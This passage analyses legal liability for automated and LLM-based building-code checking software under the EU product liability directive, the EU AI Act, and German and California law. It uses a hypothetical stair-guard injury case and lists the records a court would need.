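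A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presents the product and how people can be expected to use it, including some careless use. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, so if the maker of a checking tool knows that busy reviewers tend to accept a pass without looking, the line "for guidance only" may not help it much. For products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms, courts must also consider whether the product failed to do so. This rule arguably covers checks on escape routes but not checks for missing documents.

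The hardest question may be whether a wrong result counts as a defect in a product. The better reading seems to be that it does, because the program produced the result by running, and the directive recognises that software can cause damage through its execution. But the directive excludes information, so a mistake in an e-book gives readers no claim under it, and a software company could argue that "pass" is also just information, which the architect was free to ignore. No court can yet have tested either reading. A file that only contains the building code's text with tags, like SMARTcodes, would be closer to the e-book.

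An injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the evidence is too complex for the claimant to prove the case in the ordinary way, showing that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely can be enough. The claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works inside.
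- The company can challenge each of these presumptions.

The company can't escape liability by contract, and the directive bars national laws from capping what it owes the injured person. Its liability isn't reduced if an architect or reviewer was also careless. It has to pay the injured person and then try to recover a share from the others. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove that defence for some products.

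The directive leaves out much of the damage a false pass is likely to cause. It compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, lost personal data and damage to property that isn't used purely for work. If software passes an undersized beam and a family's house collapses, the family can claim for the house, but if an engineer finds the beam in time, the directive doesn't cover the cost of replacing it, because that is pure economic loss. A developer that has to replace 400 doors, or whose tower stands empty for a year, must rely on its contracts and national law.

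The time limit for claims also suits buildings poorly. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, but that right usually expires ten years after the company put the product on the market, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Ordinary updates do not restart the ten years. A staircase can last a century, so most of the injuries a false pass might cause could come too late for a claim.

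The member states must put the directive into their own laws, and they are doing so at different speeds. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a German news report, that the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026) found in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, as of 4 December, the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. A directive does not normally allow one private party to sue another until national law gives it effect. Until Austria passes its law, an injured Austrian would have to rely on the existing law, which the courts should read in line with the directive as far as they can.

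The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a replacement in October 2026, while centre-right members opposed more regulation, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Is a code checker "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, such as keeping logs and arranging human oversight. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a safety part of a product that certain EU laws regulate, such as a lift or a machine, or if it serves one of eight listed purposes. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement,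 migration and the administration of justice.

Building permits are not on the list of high-risk uses, so a tool that checks the designs of houses or offices is probably not high-risk. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in things like road traffic and the supply of water and gas. A program that reviews drawings before construction is not a component in that sense.

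The entry on justice comes closer because it covers AI that helps a court interpret the law and apply it to facts. An LLM does much the same when it checks a plan against a clause. The entry does not cover permit offices, which are not courts, but the same tool might be high-risk if a judge used it to decide whether a staircase violated the code.

The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a checker like COMcheck would probably fall outside it. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and will not bind the courts. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gives December 2027 as the expected start of the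 duties for the listed purposes and August 2028 for products.

### A stair guard in two countries

Suppose a code limits gaps in a stair guard to 100 mm so that a small child cannot fall through. The architect of a block of rented flats draws bars 45 mm thick, with their centres 140 mm apart. The gaps are 140 − 45 = 95 mm, and the architect records that figure in the building model. Later the architect changes to rods 10 mm thick at the same spacing. The gaps are now 130 mm, but the recorded figure is still 95 mm. The city's software passes the guard based on the recorded figure, the reviewer accepts the result, and the builder follows the drawings. A two-year-old falls through and suffers a serious head injury.

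The likely position of each party in Germany and California would be:

| Party | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Architect of record | Liable if careless | Liable if careless, and breaking a safety rule creates a presumption of carelessness |
| City | Ordinary carelessness counts only if the family can't get compensation elsewhere | Immune in most cases |
| Owner | Liable for failing to keep the stairs reasonably safe | Much the same |
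| Builder | Liable if a careful builder would have noticed the gaps | Much the same |
| Software company | Liable without proof of carelessness if the software was defective | The family must prove carelessness or persuade the court that the software is a product |

The architect is in the weakest position in both places because they changed the bars and approved the final drawings. Neither the permit nor the software's pass is a complete defence. In Germany, the firm that made the guard could also be liable under the new rules, even though it followed the architect's dimensions, because a guard that lets a child through may be a defective product.

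The family's claim against the software company would center on the recorded 95 mm gap. The company would argue that its program had worked properly and that the architect had supplied a false figure. The family would reply that a check called "stair guard" should measure the guard. If the report had included the words "gap recorded by designer as 95 mm, not measured", the company's position would be stronger, because the way a product is presented affects how much safety people can expect from it, though a warning would not excuse a tool that was otherwise unsafe. The family would also have to show that a correct result would have prevented the accident, which should not be difficult, since an architect who saw a failed guard before construction would almost certainly change it.

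How much the company might pay also depends on the country. Suppose the child's medical costs and lost future income come to 200,000, in euros or dollars, and the court sets a further 300,000 for pain and suffering and finds the architect 60% at fault and the owner and the software company 20% each. In a California negligence case, the family could collect the whole 200,000 from any of the three, but each owes only its own share of the 300,000. The software company would pay at most 200,000 + 60,000 = 260,000. If the architect had no money or insurance, the family would not recover the architect's 180,000 share for pain and suffering. In Germany, a software company liable under the new rules could have to pay all 500,000 and would bear the risk that the architect could not repay it.

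Claims can also expire. California generally bars claims against designers and builders over an obvious defect once four years have passed since construction, and a court might well consider a wide gap in a railing obvious. In Germany, the ten-year limit on the claim against the software company would run from the date the company put the product on the market, which could be some years before anyone built the stairs.

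If the owner had noticed the gaps before anyone fell, it could not have used the EU directive to recover the cost of replacing every guard in the building. It would have had to rely on its contracts with the architect and the builder.

### The records a court would need

In the staircase case, the outcome depends on details that the parties will no longer remember by the time of a trial. If the architect changed the bars after the software ran, the pass was correct and the software company has done nothing wrong. Somebody has to be able to show which came first. The following records would settle most of the disputed points:

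- **The rule.** The edition of the code, the version of the rule as the software applied it, and who approved that interpretation. This would show that the program used a limit of 100 mm and took the gap from a property.
- **The input.** The exact file the software checked, together with a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A court can then compare the bars in that file with the ones the builder installed.
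- **The software.** Its version and settings and, for an LLM, the model and its instructions. The company may have withdrawn the model by then, and even the same model can give a different answer, so the original output has to be kept as well.
- **The results.** Every item with the value found and where the value came from, including the items the software did not test.
- **The people.** Who saw the result and when, and the reason for each decision to overrule it.
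- **Later changes.** Any revised drawings and shop drawings, with the name of the person who approved each one.

The last of these would have mattered most in Kansas City, where the fabricator and the engineers disagreed about how the change to the rods came about. *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse communication case study* dates the change to a series of disputed communications in January and February 1979.

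No single party holds all of this. The software company has the rule and the model, the city has the reviewer's decisions, and the architect has the successive versions of the design. A city's contract with the software company would have to state who keeps what and for how long. Ten years would match the EU directive, but in England people can bring claims over unfit homes after 15 years. England already requires owners of higher-risk buildings to keep a digital record of safety information, which the industry calls the "golden thread", for the life of the building. The results of automated checks could be kept in that record.

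Good records can hurt the party that keeps them, as the firm in Kansas City found with its own policies. A log may show, for example, that a reviewer spent four seconds on the stair guard. The EU directive only partly removes the incentive to keep no records. A company that withholds evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective, but this does not cover logs that were never made. The same presumption applies to a product that lacks logging required by law, but the AI Act's logging duty probably does not apply to code checkers, because the Act probably does not treat them as high-risk. The family could still argue that the missing evidence made its case excessively difficult to prove, but a judge would decide whether to accept that argument.

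A city can more easily require logs when it buys the software than a family can after an accident. A sufficient log entry for the stair guard would fit on a few lines: the code edition and rule version, the file's hash, "gap 95 mm, read from designer's record, not measured", and the name of the reviewer who accepted it.
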